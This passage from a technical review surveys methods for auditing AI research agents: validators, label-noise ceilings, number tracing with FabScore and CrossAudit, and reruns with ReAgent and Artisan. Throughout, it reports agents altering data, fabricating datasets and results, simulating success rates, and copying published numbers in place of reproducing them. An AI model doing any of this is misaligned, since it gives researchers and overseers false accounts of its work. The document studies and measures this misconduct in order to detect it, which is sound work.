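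| | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 4 |
| Either | 112 | 4 |

The validator did better than the model on every type of fault that Dong had designed it to catch. The model helped with faults that require some understanding of the columns. It flagged 20 faulty tables that the validator had missed and correctly described the fault in 18 of them: nine had mixed units and nine had two columns swapped. In one superconductor table, it argued that if the atoms in a compound differ in radius by 135 picometres, their average radius can't be 1.6 picometres. Dong had converted that one value to ångströms. Converting the units may have made some of these cases a little easier, because it left telltale strings of decimals in two of the four tables, although the model never cited them.

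The model flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the target, the quantity to predict, among 30% of the rows. Each value in these tables is plausible on its own, so reading row by row doesn't reveal either error. To find duplicates among 120 rows, the model would have to compare 7,140 pairs. A short program does this instantly, and the validator caught the duplicates. A shuffled target is harder to detect, even for a program, which has to estimate how the target normally depends on the other columns and then look for rows that don't fit. The validator had no such test, so those 20 tables make up most of the 28 that neither method flagged.

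The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables, and for at least 48 of those its response contradicted the file, for example by giving the wrong number of rows. Most of these mistakes concern things a program can count, so an auditor with tools should count them before the model assesses the table.

### A score above the ceiling

Sometimes a score alone shows that the data must have changed, as in Luo and colleagues' label-noise test. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, with 20,000 sequences for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. In one version, the researchers secretly flipped a random 20% of the validation and test labels but left the training labels correct.

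Suppose a network follows the true rule on a share *a* of the test sequences. Where the labels are correct, it scores *a*. Where they are flipped, it scores only when it breaks the rule, which happens on a share 1 − *a*. Its expected accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

A perfect network, with *a* = 1, scores 80%. To do better, it would have to predict which labels Luo and colleagues had flipped, which it can't learn through legitimate training because the flips are random. With 10,000 test sequences, luck can add at most about one percentage point.

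Two of The AI Scientist v2's runs with 20% noise reported an impossible score of 100%. The score showed that something was wrong, but Luo and colleagues had to read the code to learn that the system had changed the data and had not used the test labels.

The test is much less useful when a score falls below the ceiling, because such a score doesn't show that the data is intact. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs used altered data, and one of them reported 80.30%, which is too close to 80% to raise suspicion. Agent Laboratory made up a dataset in a run that reported 66%, below that run's 70% ceiling. Its paper didn't disclose this, and only the code and logs revealed it. Real datasets also rarely have a known ceiling, so whoever commissions the research would have to add the noise in advance and hide it from the research agent.

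### Errors that show only when the code runs

Gwardys's library torchtest2, released in October 2026, runs 18 deterministic checks on a neural network. It needs only the network and one batch of data, and a typical run takes about a second. One check replaces the first item in the batch with a copy of the second and confirms that the outputs for all the other items stay the same. Another confirms that every trainable part of the network receives a gradient, the signal that determines how training will change that part. A third measures the network's loss, a measure of its error, before training. With ten classes, the loss should be close to ln 10, or about 2.3, the value for a network that gives every class the same probability.

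The batch check uncovered a real bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the popular library timm. One line calls `repeat` instead of `repeat_interleave`, so it copies a value for each image in the order A, B, A, B when the next step needs A, A, B, B. Information from one image leaks into the prediction for another, and a prediction can change with the batch size, but the training curves look normal. To notice the bug by reading the code, an auditor would have to know how another part of the code orders its data.

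Gwardys tested torchtest2 on 191 networks of types not used in its development, inserting up to 17 kinds of bug into each. It caught 78% of the 2,561 planted bugs. A tool that monitors the first 100 training steps caught 48%, and the commonly recommended check that a network can memorise one batch caught 22%. torchtest2 also reported a failure on 14 of the unmodified networks in at least one of three runs. Eight of those findings were correct, five were false alarms and one came from the test set-up.

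Gwardys reviewed 28 PyTorch bugs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, nine of which were silent, and 18 silent errors from a research project on training failures. Only six of these 27 real silent errors were of a kind that torchtest2 could detect. Gwardys was able to test five of the six, and the library flagged them all. The other 21 were outside the network itself, in the training loop, the data handling, the underlying software or the way several machines share the work. One of them was an accuracy score computed on mismatched shapes, like the owl example.

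A model reading the code might detect some of the errors that torchtest2 can't. In one of the Stack Overflow bugs, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, which has the same effect as the shuffled targets that GPT-5.6 Terra never detected in Dong's tables. The error is visible in a few lines of the code, but once the program has saved the shuffled data, only a calculation over many rows can reveal it. An auditor should therefore get the script that prepared the data along with the data.

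Correct experiment code can still produce wrong results if a library it uses has a bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports 31 silent bugs in two recent versions of PyTorch. Four produced wrong outputs, while seven only displayed a wrong message. More than half of the 31 involved interactions between functions, so testing each function separately would not have exposed them.

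Language models can help trace such errors if they have a trusted program to compare the suspect one with. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models efficiently. One bug in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30% without warning, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. EKKA runs the same prompts through the suspect program and a slower, trusted one. A language model works out which components correspond, then writes code to line up their intermediate results. A fixed calculation divides the suspect program's error by the error that ordinary rounding causes in the trusted one. The ratios were near 1 for correct components and ranged from about 3 to more than 1,000 for faulty ones.

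With Claude Sonnet 4.5, EKKA named the faulty component among its top three suspects in 80% of first attempts on 17 real bugs. Two general coding agents, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, did much worse with the same model, although they had the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the problem. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to EKKA's step-by-step comparison with a trusted version. But a research agent's new method often has no trusted version, and all three systems were told from the start that a bug existed.

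### Newer models on silent training bugs

Published tests of the newest models mostly measure bug repair. The benchmark *BuggyMLE* (November 2026) plants bugs in machine learning pipelines, with ten in each of its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the code at nearly all the faulty places and fixed most of the bugs. The benchmark uses "silent" more narrowly than usual, for bugs that affect only the predictions on hidden test data. Bugs that also lower the validation score, which the agent can see, count as visible. All ten models tested fixed a smaller share of the silent bugs than of the visible ones.

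*BuggyMLE* also shows that a recovered test score is weak evidence of a complete repair. In some of the ten-bug tasks, the score returned to its proper level while bugs remained in the code. This gap between the score and the repairs was widest for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Some of the remaining bugs may have had little effect on that test set but could still matter when someone reuses the code on other data.

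SilentTrain Bench, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced in October, guards against this by testing the repaired behaviour directly. Each task is a complete code repository with one training bug that raises no error. In one, an epoch (a full pass through the training data) ends without processing any batches. In another, the reported total loss leaves out one of its terms. The model has to reproduce the fault, fix it and run a command that exercises the repaired code. A hidden test then checks the repair, so a convincing explanation isn't enough to pass.

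A repair task reveals that there is a bug to find, whereas an auditor has to decide whether a project that ran normally contains one at all. A high repair score would therefore probably overstate how many silent training errors the same model would find in an ordinary audit.

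## Can a model tell whether reported numbers come from the experiments?

A paper can be wrong even when its experiment code is correct, because the research agent may report the wrong results. To check a reported number, an auditor traces it backwards through the artifacts. In the bird project, it would start with the 91.4% in the paper, look for that value in the results file, find the log line it came from, and read the part of `evaluate.py` that printed that line. At every step, the value must match and must refer to the same network, test set, measure and number of runs.

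Errors can enter at any of these steps. In one paper that *Beyond fabrication* examined, the research agent reported an overhead of 1.57 times for a quantum computing method, but the 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that one step took. Meng and colleagues found that the AI Scientist v2 had reported a score from the wrong run. It gave 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The 25.39 came from an ablation, a variant that changes or removes one component to see how much it matters. Four of the seven AI Scientist v2 papers whose scores failed to reproduce had this problem.

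A number can also match its log line and still be wrong if the code that printed the line didn't run the experiment the paper describes. Sometimes the submitted files contain nothing to compare with the paper. Claude Code found this when it audited submission 284 to Agents4Science, whose authors had put all their results in an external repository.

### Finding the right source for a number

*Beyond fabrication* reports human labels for 256 numbers from 18 papers by research agents. Of the 211 that weren't settings or extraction errors, the labellers traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but described something else, and only six weren't in the files. Some of those six came from earlier publications, and others may be calculations that the agent never saved, so a number's absence from the files doesn't prove that the agent invented it.

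A plain search of the files would fail to catch most false numbers, because large projects contain so many values. When the researchers shifted the last decimal place of each reported number by seven, 88% of the false values still matched a value in the files.

Their checker, a fixed program, therefore compares words as well. It collects the words around the number in the paper (*C*) and the words that label a matching value in the files (*E*), such as a column heading or a file name, and computes

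score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator is the number of words the two lists share, and the denominator lowers the score for long labels that overlap with everything. The program also scores ten decoys, which are false values slightly above and below the reported one. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

One agent's paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Its files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as a result. That value matched 24 entries in the files, but the highest-scoring one, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold.

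The bird paper's 91.4% would probably pass. Suppose the words near it are "mean", "test", "accuracy", "time" and "day", and the results file labels the value with "time", "run1", "test" and "accuracy". The lists share three of their six distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.55. None of the decoys, which range from 90.4 to 92.4, is in the file. The checker would accept the best run's accuracy as the average of five runs, because the missing word "mean" barely lowers the score.

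Such mistakes were uncommon in the test, where human labels supported 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. But its recall was low, since it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. Given the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files, it accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. It seems to have more trouble rejecting a plausible but wrong match than recognising a good one. Using both methods helped. Of 129 numbers not used to tune either method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The model depended on the checker to find the candidate matches, so its score doesn't show how well it would search a large folder alone.

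### FabScore, stage by stage

In *FABSCORE* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent trace reported numbers into the code. Their system, FabScore, works in four stages.

The agent first reads the paper and lists each result as a separate claim. The list includes every number in the results tables, every figure, and any numerical result in the text that isn't already in a table. It leaves out settings, such as the number of training passes.

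The second stage is a static audit of each claim against the code and stored files. The agent can settle some claims immediately, for instance when a log contradicts the paper. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind it, because an image of the graph isn't enough.

The third stage is a dynamic audit of the claims that are still open. If a file is missing, the agent must first try to recreate it with the project's own code.

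Finally, each claim gets one of six verdicts. The table combines the two for claims that the agent could not settle, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", as unverifiable:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, files or a new run support the claim | 50.0% | |
| Unverifiable | The code is missing or the evidence is too thin | 28.8% | |
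| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% | Made-up data replaces real data (64.6%) |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% | Simulated or typed-in values replace part of the experiment (44.6%) |
| Result fabrication | The code matches the paper, but its output does not | 3.0% | Stored logs or files contradict the number (85.9%) |

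If a claim has several problems, the agent records the earliest one in the order data, experiment, result. Missing code never counts as fabrication.

The shares come from 6,978 claims in 144 papers, and the three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the fabrications by cause. Typed-in values were the main cause of experiment fabrication, followed by wrong formulas or measures (24.0%) and steps that ran differently from the description (18.8%).

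The 85.9% is encouraging for auditors that can't run code, because they can find those errors by comparing the reported numbers with the stored files. In one FARS paper, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in the results file was 2.2. Only 10.2% of result fabrications were found through a new run.

Only 206 of the 1,479 fabrications were result fabrications. Nearly four fifths were experiment fabrications, and for many of those, tracing the number to a file or log would not reveal the problem. Submission 220 to Agents4Science reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. Its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful attempts. A number like this can match the results file and the log, so an auditor has to read the code to find out that nobody measured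 it.

The rates varied widely by source:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 13 |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 15 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 16 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 22 |
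| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 3 |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, but FabScore left more than two thirds of their claims unverified. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. The low rate for FARS fits human reviews of a larger set of its papers. Tang and colleagues report that 21 of those 282 reviews mentioned fabricated results.

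The 1,479 fabrications were also clustered in 69 papers, an average of 21 per paper, because one script that simulates its results can invalidate a whole table. About half the papers had no fabrication that FabScore detected, so the 21.2% rate isn't typical of individual papers.

Reviewers who read only the text miss most fabrications. Chen and colleagues compared the 1,027 fabrications in Agents4Science papers with the conference's AI-written reviews. The reviews raised concerns about 13.8% of the fabrications. Most of the reviews that did so pointed to contradictions within the paper, and only about 4% pointed to a mismatch between the text and the code.

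### How many fabrications did FabScore miss?

Six experts checked FabScore's flags on 30 of the papers. They tested two versions of FabScore, one using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and the other using Codex with GPT-5.4. Two experts judged each flag separately and then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 144 | 337 |
| Flags that experts confirmed | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
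| Confirmed flags with the right type of fabrication | 119 | 249 |

Experts judged that in 54 of its 67 wrong flags, Codex had called something a fabrication when there was too little evidence to tell. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because its flags were more precise.

The experts didn't look for missed fabrications, so the study has no figure for recall. The counts do set an upper limit on it under one condition. Suppose both agents had worked from the same list of claims. The 30 papers would then contain at least the 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed for Codex, and Claude Code found 142:

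recall ≤ 142 / 270 ≈ 53%

This limit on Claude Code's recall holds however much the two sets of flags overlap. If all 142 of Claude Code's flags are among Codex's 270, the papers contain at least 270 fabrications. If some of them are not, or if both agents missed others, the total is higher and Claude Code's recall is lower. If the same limit applied to all 144 papers, the true share of fabricated claims would be at least about 40%, rather than 21.2%.

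The condition may well fail, however, because each agent extracts its own claims in the first stage. Codex may have made a longer list, for example by splitting a sentence into three claims or listing table cells separately where Claude Code combined them. If one script simulated a whole table, one agent might then record 40 fabrications and the other 10, although both found the same problem. A fair comparison would give both agents the same list of claims.

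The experts didn't check the "verified" verdicts either, so the 50% is less certain than the precision figures might suggest. An agent that can see the paper can confirm a number too easily. Dong and colleagues report that in SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test of reproducing social science results, agents sometimes returned the number printed in the paper when missing materials made the result impossible to reproduce. Tracing can also produce false alarms. The organisers of a reproduction project at ICML 2026 withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after discovering that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units.

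### Making the writer name its source

Reported numbers are easier to trace if the research agent records the source of each one as it writes. ScientistOne, a research agent from Meng and colleagues, does this with source tags. In 15 of its papers, a fixed check matched 627 of 639 numbers to the log lines given in their tags. Most of the 12 failures were extraction mistakes, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result, and two to four were real mismatches.

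That result is less impressive than it looks because the program accepts differences of up to 5%. The bird paper's 91.4% is about 4% above the true average of 87.9%, so it would pass even if the tag pointed to the correct line. Many machine learning papers report improvements smaller than 5%.

CrossAudit, the system Zhaohe Dong studied, is stricter. One model writes the scientific work and saves it in a repository that records every version. For every number in its report, the model must name a file and quote the passage that contains the number, and a number without a source fails automatically. A deterministic check then looks up the passage in that exact version and compares the two. Other checks test whether units agree and whether every input file exists.

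A second model, from a different company, then reads the same files along with the results of the checks. CrossAudit will not run if its settings list the same company for both models. A failed check blocks the work whatever the second model reports. If only the second model finds a problem, the project's settings determine whether that blocks the work or goes to a person for review. Blocked work returns to the first model, which by default has three rounds to fix it.

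To test the design on reported results, Dong took 74 short scientific programs that had passed tests written by scientists. Dong put each in a small package with its inputs, a script to run it, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report, then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 of the copies, the files disagreed, for example because the report had two digits swapped or gave the value from another test. In the other 25, Dong made the same change in the log, the results file and the report, either multiplying the result by 1,000 or altering it by 5%. GPT-5.6 Terra read every package four times.

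| | Mismatches flagged (of 49) | Consistent errors flagged (of 25) | Clean packages flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 49, after seeing the checks' findings | 23 | 12 |

The checks missed all 25 consistent errors because they compare files with one another, and these files agreed. The model could find them because it worked out from the code and inputs what the result should have been, then compared that with the report. In one package, it calculated a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 1, while the report gave 1,000.

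The model can miscalculate, and two of its 23 correct flags rested on faulty arithmetic. It also flagged 12 clean packages, although eight of those flags identified real defects in how Dong had built them, such as a report that gave the wrong source for the program's inputs. Of the other four, three rested on wrong calculations and one on a syntax error that didn't exist. The checks raised no false flags, and they only have to compare two values.

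These programs were short and output only a few numbers, so a model could work through them by hand. It couldn't work out the bird network's accuracy from `train.py` this way, because the accuracy depends on thousands of small adjustments during training. It might notice a score that was 1,000 times too large, but probably not one that was 5% too high. The result of 23 out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would catch consistent errors in machine learning experiments.

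The same weakness affects proposals to make authors share their logs. *Position* (2026) recommends that authors submit the logs behind their main claims, with training curves, so that reviewers can compare them with the paper. This comparison would expose many mismatches but not Dong's consistent errors, because a log is good evidence only if the experiment code wrote it and nobody has edited it since. A log saved where the research agent can't change it would be more convincing. Even an authentic log wouldn't expose the simulated success rate in submission 220, since the code did produce that number.

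### How often papers and files disagree, by agent

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 39 papers each, three on each of 13 computer science topics. Two of the researchers then examined every paper along with its code and results. They also had reviews from the three agents, which had read-only access to the same files.

| Research agent | Papers that contradict their files | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
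|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% |

The contradictions include both wrong numbers and methods or settings that the code doesn't contain. Kimi Code invented some results and reported comparisons with methods it never ran. It planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time on the whole project, about 4 hours compared with 7 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it planned more than it could carry out.

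Codex's low rate partly reflects the small scope of its studies. It planned fewer than six experiments per paper and often presented the work as a pilot study. Its numbers nearly always matched its files, but two fifths of its papers had too little evidence to support much of a conclusion.

*Beyond fabrication* found similarly large differences among newer agents. Its checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These figures are minimums because the checker misses most traceable numbers. It missed them at about the same rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents, so differences in its recall probably don't explain the gap.

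The papers by Claude Opus 5.5 show why it matters which numbers an auditor selects. A model acting as the benchmark's integrity judge rated these papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 99% of their numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Yet the checker certified only 14%. The judge had applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, mostly to headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but sat in sentences crowded with other figures, and some had been calculated by the agent while writing and never saved.

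*Beyond fabrication* recommends that research agents insert numbers from the results files automatically instead of retyping them. It estimates that this would remove most of the misattribution it observed. An auditor would then have a recorded source for every number, including the minor ones that a judge is unlikely to select.

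## What does an auditor gain by running the code?

An auditor that can run the code can check what it does instead of predicting it from reading. It can also modify part of the code or its inputs and see whether the result changes as it should. The simplest step is to rebuild the software environment (the libraries and versions the code needs) and repeat the experiment. In the bird project, that means training the network five more times. If the new average is about 88%, the reported 91.4% is probably wrong.

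But a plain rerun repeats the experiment's mistakes as well. Clips from one recording would still be in both the training and test sets, and the leak would inflate the new score as much as the old one. To find errors like this, the auditor has to change something:

| Change | In the bird project | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one input | Give each clip a random time of day | Accuracy stays the same, so the network isn't using the time |
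| Remove a component | Delete the part of the network that handles the time of day | Accuracy stays the same, so the component adds nothing |
| Use data with a known answer | Give each recording a random species label | Accuracy stays well above chance |

The random labels work because they are unrelated to the birds. With ten equally common species, a network tested on new recordings can only guess, so it should score about 10%. If clips from the same recordings are in both the training and test sets, the network can learn which background hiss goes with which label and score much higher. All clips from a recording must share one random label, because if each clip got its own, the network would score about 10% even with the leak.

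### Which repairs an auditor may make

Research code often fails on another computer. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, OpenAI's 2026 report on coding agents and scientific software by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, cites a study by Ana Trisovic and colleagues of more than 9,000 published R scripts. In a clean environment, 74% failed on the first run, and 56% still failed after automated cleaning. An auditor would therefore learn little from many projects without repairing their code, but if it repairs freely, it may end up testing its own code.

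Agents can now do much of the repair work needed to get research code running. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 questions about the results of 54 published studies. An agent can answer nearly all of the questions by running the original code on the original data. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly. It got the code running every time, although libraries were missing and some file paths existed only on the original researcher's computer. Codex with GPT-5.3 answered 62.1% correctly and produced no answer to 17.8% of the questions. Apart from ten deliberately impossible questions, the benchmark includes only results that came out identically in three manual runs, so the scores measure the agents' skill rather than the reliability of social science.

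ReAgent, the auditing system that *Beyond the Text* presents, may correct file paths and environment settings, but it may not change the method or the algorithms. In the bird project, an auditor following this rule could install an older library or point `train.py` to the right folder. It couldn't shorten the training or correct the misspelt column name and still call the run a reproduction. Because the misspelling is itself a finding, the auditor should first run the code with the misspelling left in, record the result, and then correct the name in a separate run to see whether the time of day helps.

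Even a sensible repair can hide an error if the agent is working towards a known result. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a published table. It sees the table with the digits hidden, and after each attempt it is told which values match. One table reported p-values (a measure of statistical evidence) corrected for running many tests, but the published code saved them before applying the correction. Artisan's first script gave the uncorrected values and failed. The agent worked out why, added the correction and passed.

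The repair is a success for someone who wants a working script, but it removed the mismatch between the paper and its code, which was the finding for an auditor. That mismatch isn't among the 20 inconsistencies that Baek and Pradel list.

### ReAgent's audit of 96 repositories

ReAgent works in two stages. In the static stage, it turns each claim in a report into a *claim contract*, a structured record of the method's components, the dataset, the settings, the measure and the reported result. It then reads the repository, starting with the instructions and configuration files, and links each contract to the code that should support it. It checks for missing methods, wrong settings and broken dependencies, and lists the claims to test, with the resources needed and the output expected for each.

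In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the tests and another installs the software, obtains the data and runs the experiments. The system saves the commands, settings, logs and outputs so that a person can trace each verdict. After each round, the planning agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to try another route. Each tested claim gets one of four outcomes:

- *Matched*: the run supports the reported result.
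- *Mismatched*: the run contradicts it.
- *Blocked*: missing or unusable material prevents a proper test.
- *Not Reproduced*: the attempt fails to recover the result for some other reason.

The researchers tested ReAgent on projects by AutoSOTA, a research agent that looks for better-performing AI models. They excluded 92 of its 188 published repositories. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a *checkpoint*, the saved state of a trained network. An auditor could still have read the code in those 79 but couldn't have repeated the experiments. The results describe only the remaining projects, about half of the total, which had fairly complete materials.

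Of the remaining 96 repositories, 28 had at least one static inconsistency, a problem visible without running the code. The most common were code that differed substantially from the described method (10 cases) and data leakage (7). For example, one report credited an improvement to adding each person's estimated probability of receiving a treatment as an input, but the code used a different technique.

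The researchers compared ReAgent with Codex and with an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' single-prompt auditor. All three used GPT-5.4, and a repository counted as flagged if the auditor reported any inconsistency. The paper gives percentages, from which these counts follow:

| Auditor | Flawed repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
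| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| Adapted single-prompt auditor | 28 | 66 | 30% |

ReAgent's recall of 82.14% means it caught 23 of the 28 flawed repositories, and its accuracy of 78.13% means it judged 75 of all 96 repositories correctly. The other 52 correct decisions were sound repositories that it passed, so it wrongly flagged the remaining 16 sound ones.

The adapted auditor flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it can tell flawed repositories from sound ones. It may have flagged so many partly because any single flag counted against a repository. In Luo and colleagues' own test, the auditor flagged about 30% of sound projects on each of four questions. If those false alarms were independent, about 76% of sound projects (1 − 0.7⁴) would get at least one.

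The list of real errors is also uncertain. Three Claude models proposed candidates, and three of the researchers verified them and inspected the repositories where no issue had turned up. Lists compiled this way can miss errors, so some of the 16 flags on "sound" repositories may be correct, and all three auditors' recall may be too high.

These scores come from the static stage, so they can't show what ReAgent gained by running code. The reproduction results are more informative:

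| | Reported numbers reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No static inconsistency | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Static inconsistency | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

Even a perfect static audit would pass all 68 repositories in the top row, but only 25 of them reproduced their reported numbers. Some of the other 43 had broken or incomplete evaluation code, so their reported numbers aren't necessarily wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the 43 ran properly but gave different numbers.

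Running the code can't replace reading it either. Eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers still didn't do what their reports described, and ReAgent's static stage caught seven of the eight. Static inconsistencies affected 24% of the repositories that reproduced their numbers and 32% of those that didn't. That difference is small for groups of this size, so reproducing a number is weak evidence that the code follows the described method.

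ReAgent matched the human verdict on whether a run supported the reported results for 87 of the 96 repositories, and Codex did so for 76. How much a run adds also depends on the files the research agent leaves behind, since FabScore found most result fabrications from stored files alone.

### How a rerun can mislead

An auditor who gets a different result needs to know why it differs before treating it as evidence of an error. One AutoSOTA project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. But ReAgent could run only the final evaluation step, because the file that should have held the trained network contained a web page, so it recorded the claim as Blocked instead of Mismatched.

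Saving computation can cause the same kind of mistake. Another AutoSOTA report gave an improvement from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex tested a simplified version and concluded that it couldn't verify the improvement, but ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. In the STAI-X 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues likewise found that most unsuccessful checks gave no reason to ask the authors for changes.

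Random variation is another source of differences. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that 83% of research systems release code, but only 38% release their run records and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. It concludes that independent re-execution is impossible without these records and seeds, which seems too strong. An auditor without the seed can't repeat a run exactly, but it can run the experiment several times and check whether the reported score falls within the normal range. In the bird project, four of the five runs scored between 86.8% and 87.5%, so a reported average of 91.4% would stand out.

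A matching number can mislead as well, because an agent may have copied it. Baek and Pradel sort the scripts that give the right numbers into three kinds:

- A *copied-results* script prints values that are already in the files or the paper.
- A *last-mile* script recomputes the table from stored raw data.
- A *full* reproduction also generates the raw data, as far as that is practical.

In the bird project, averaging the accuracies in the five logs would be a last-mile reproduction. It would show that the 91.4% figure is false, but the auditor would need a new training run to test whether the code produces scores like those in the logs.

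Baek and Pradel tested whether agents could reproduce 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. With GPT-5.1, a general coding agent called Mini-SWE-Agent produced the right numbers for 26 tables, but it had copied 12 of them. Another agent, Artisan, adds a judge, a smaller model that reads each successful script and rejects copies. With the judge, Artisan properly reproduced 44 tables and copied two. Without it, Artisan properly reproduced 27 and copied 21.

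Hiding a paper's results table is not enough to stop agents from copying its results. In a sample of 30 scripts that copied results, 12 took them from stored result files, seven extracted the table from the paper's PDF, seven reused output saved in notebooks, and three relied on numbers in the text around the table. The remaining script came from an agent that had found the preprint online.

The judge wrongly accepted three of those 30 scripts and rejected two of 60 sound ones. One of the two sound scripts it rejected ran an analysis and then copied the file the analysis had just produced. The judge couldn't run anything, so it couldn't tell whether the file had been there from the start. An auditor with tools could delete the file, run the script and check whether the script recreates it.

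Actually rerunning the code exposed errors that earlier checks had missed. With Artisan's help, Baek and Pradel found 20 inconsistencies between papers and their artifacts, affecting 13 of the 23 papers. Conference reviewers had already examined all 23 papers' artifacts and awarded them badges for reusability. Nine inconsistencies arose because the public files differed from those used for the paper, five came from mistakes in transcribing numbers, four from rounding, and two from errors in the code or data. Baek and Pradel reported all except the rounding errors to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14 of the 16. In each case, a person still had to decide whether the paper, the artifacts or Artisan's script was wrong.

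An agent may also return the paper's number when it has nothing to run, as happened with the ten impossible questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Data or code is missing for these, and the agent should say so. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study, also tried a prompt that encouraged the agents to choose the analysis closest to the published one. Each agent attempted the ten questions three times under each condition, for 30 answers in all:

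| What the agent received | Correct answers, Claude Code | Correct answers, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 30 | 30 |
| Code, data and paper | 19 | 27 |
| Code, data, paper and the prompt to match it | 21 | 18 |

With the paper available, Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers. The extra prompt seems to have made only Codex worse, although ten questions are too few to be sure. A safer procedure is to hide the reported results from the agent that runs the code and have a fixed program compare the numbers afterwards. Withholding the whole paper, however, would also remove its explanation of how to run the analysis. Access to the paper reduced the share of questions for which Codex produced no answer from 17.8% to 12.2%.

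The auditor's test can also be wrong. In HelixForge, one of the projects in OpenAI's report, an agent worked on a program that inserts known mutations into DNA sequencing data. One audit check of the balance between the two DNA strands raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent changed the program in response.

### Calibration against simulated data

When an experiment has no known answer, an auditor can sometimes create one. In another project from OpenAI's report, Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, an R package that researchers use to study, for example, how consumers choose between cameras. Much of the package consists of *samplers*, which produce thousands of random draws from the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values for an unknown quantity given the data.

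Two correct samplers won't produce identical draws, so Bai and Ho compared averages. A sampler passed if its averages were within 0.25 standard deviations of those from a reference sampler. The rewritten versions of the existing samplers passed. The agent also added two new samplers, HMC and NUTS. Their averages differed from the reference by less than 0.1 standard deviations on two simulated models of consumer choice. Yet both samplers had a bug that gave them the wrong step sizes, and NUTS also had an error in how it built its path through the possible values.

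The path error came to light through *simulation-based calibration*, which works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" value from the *prior*, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any data.
2. Use the model to simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset to get, for example, 99 draws.
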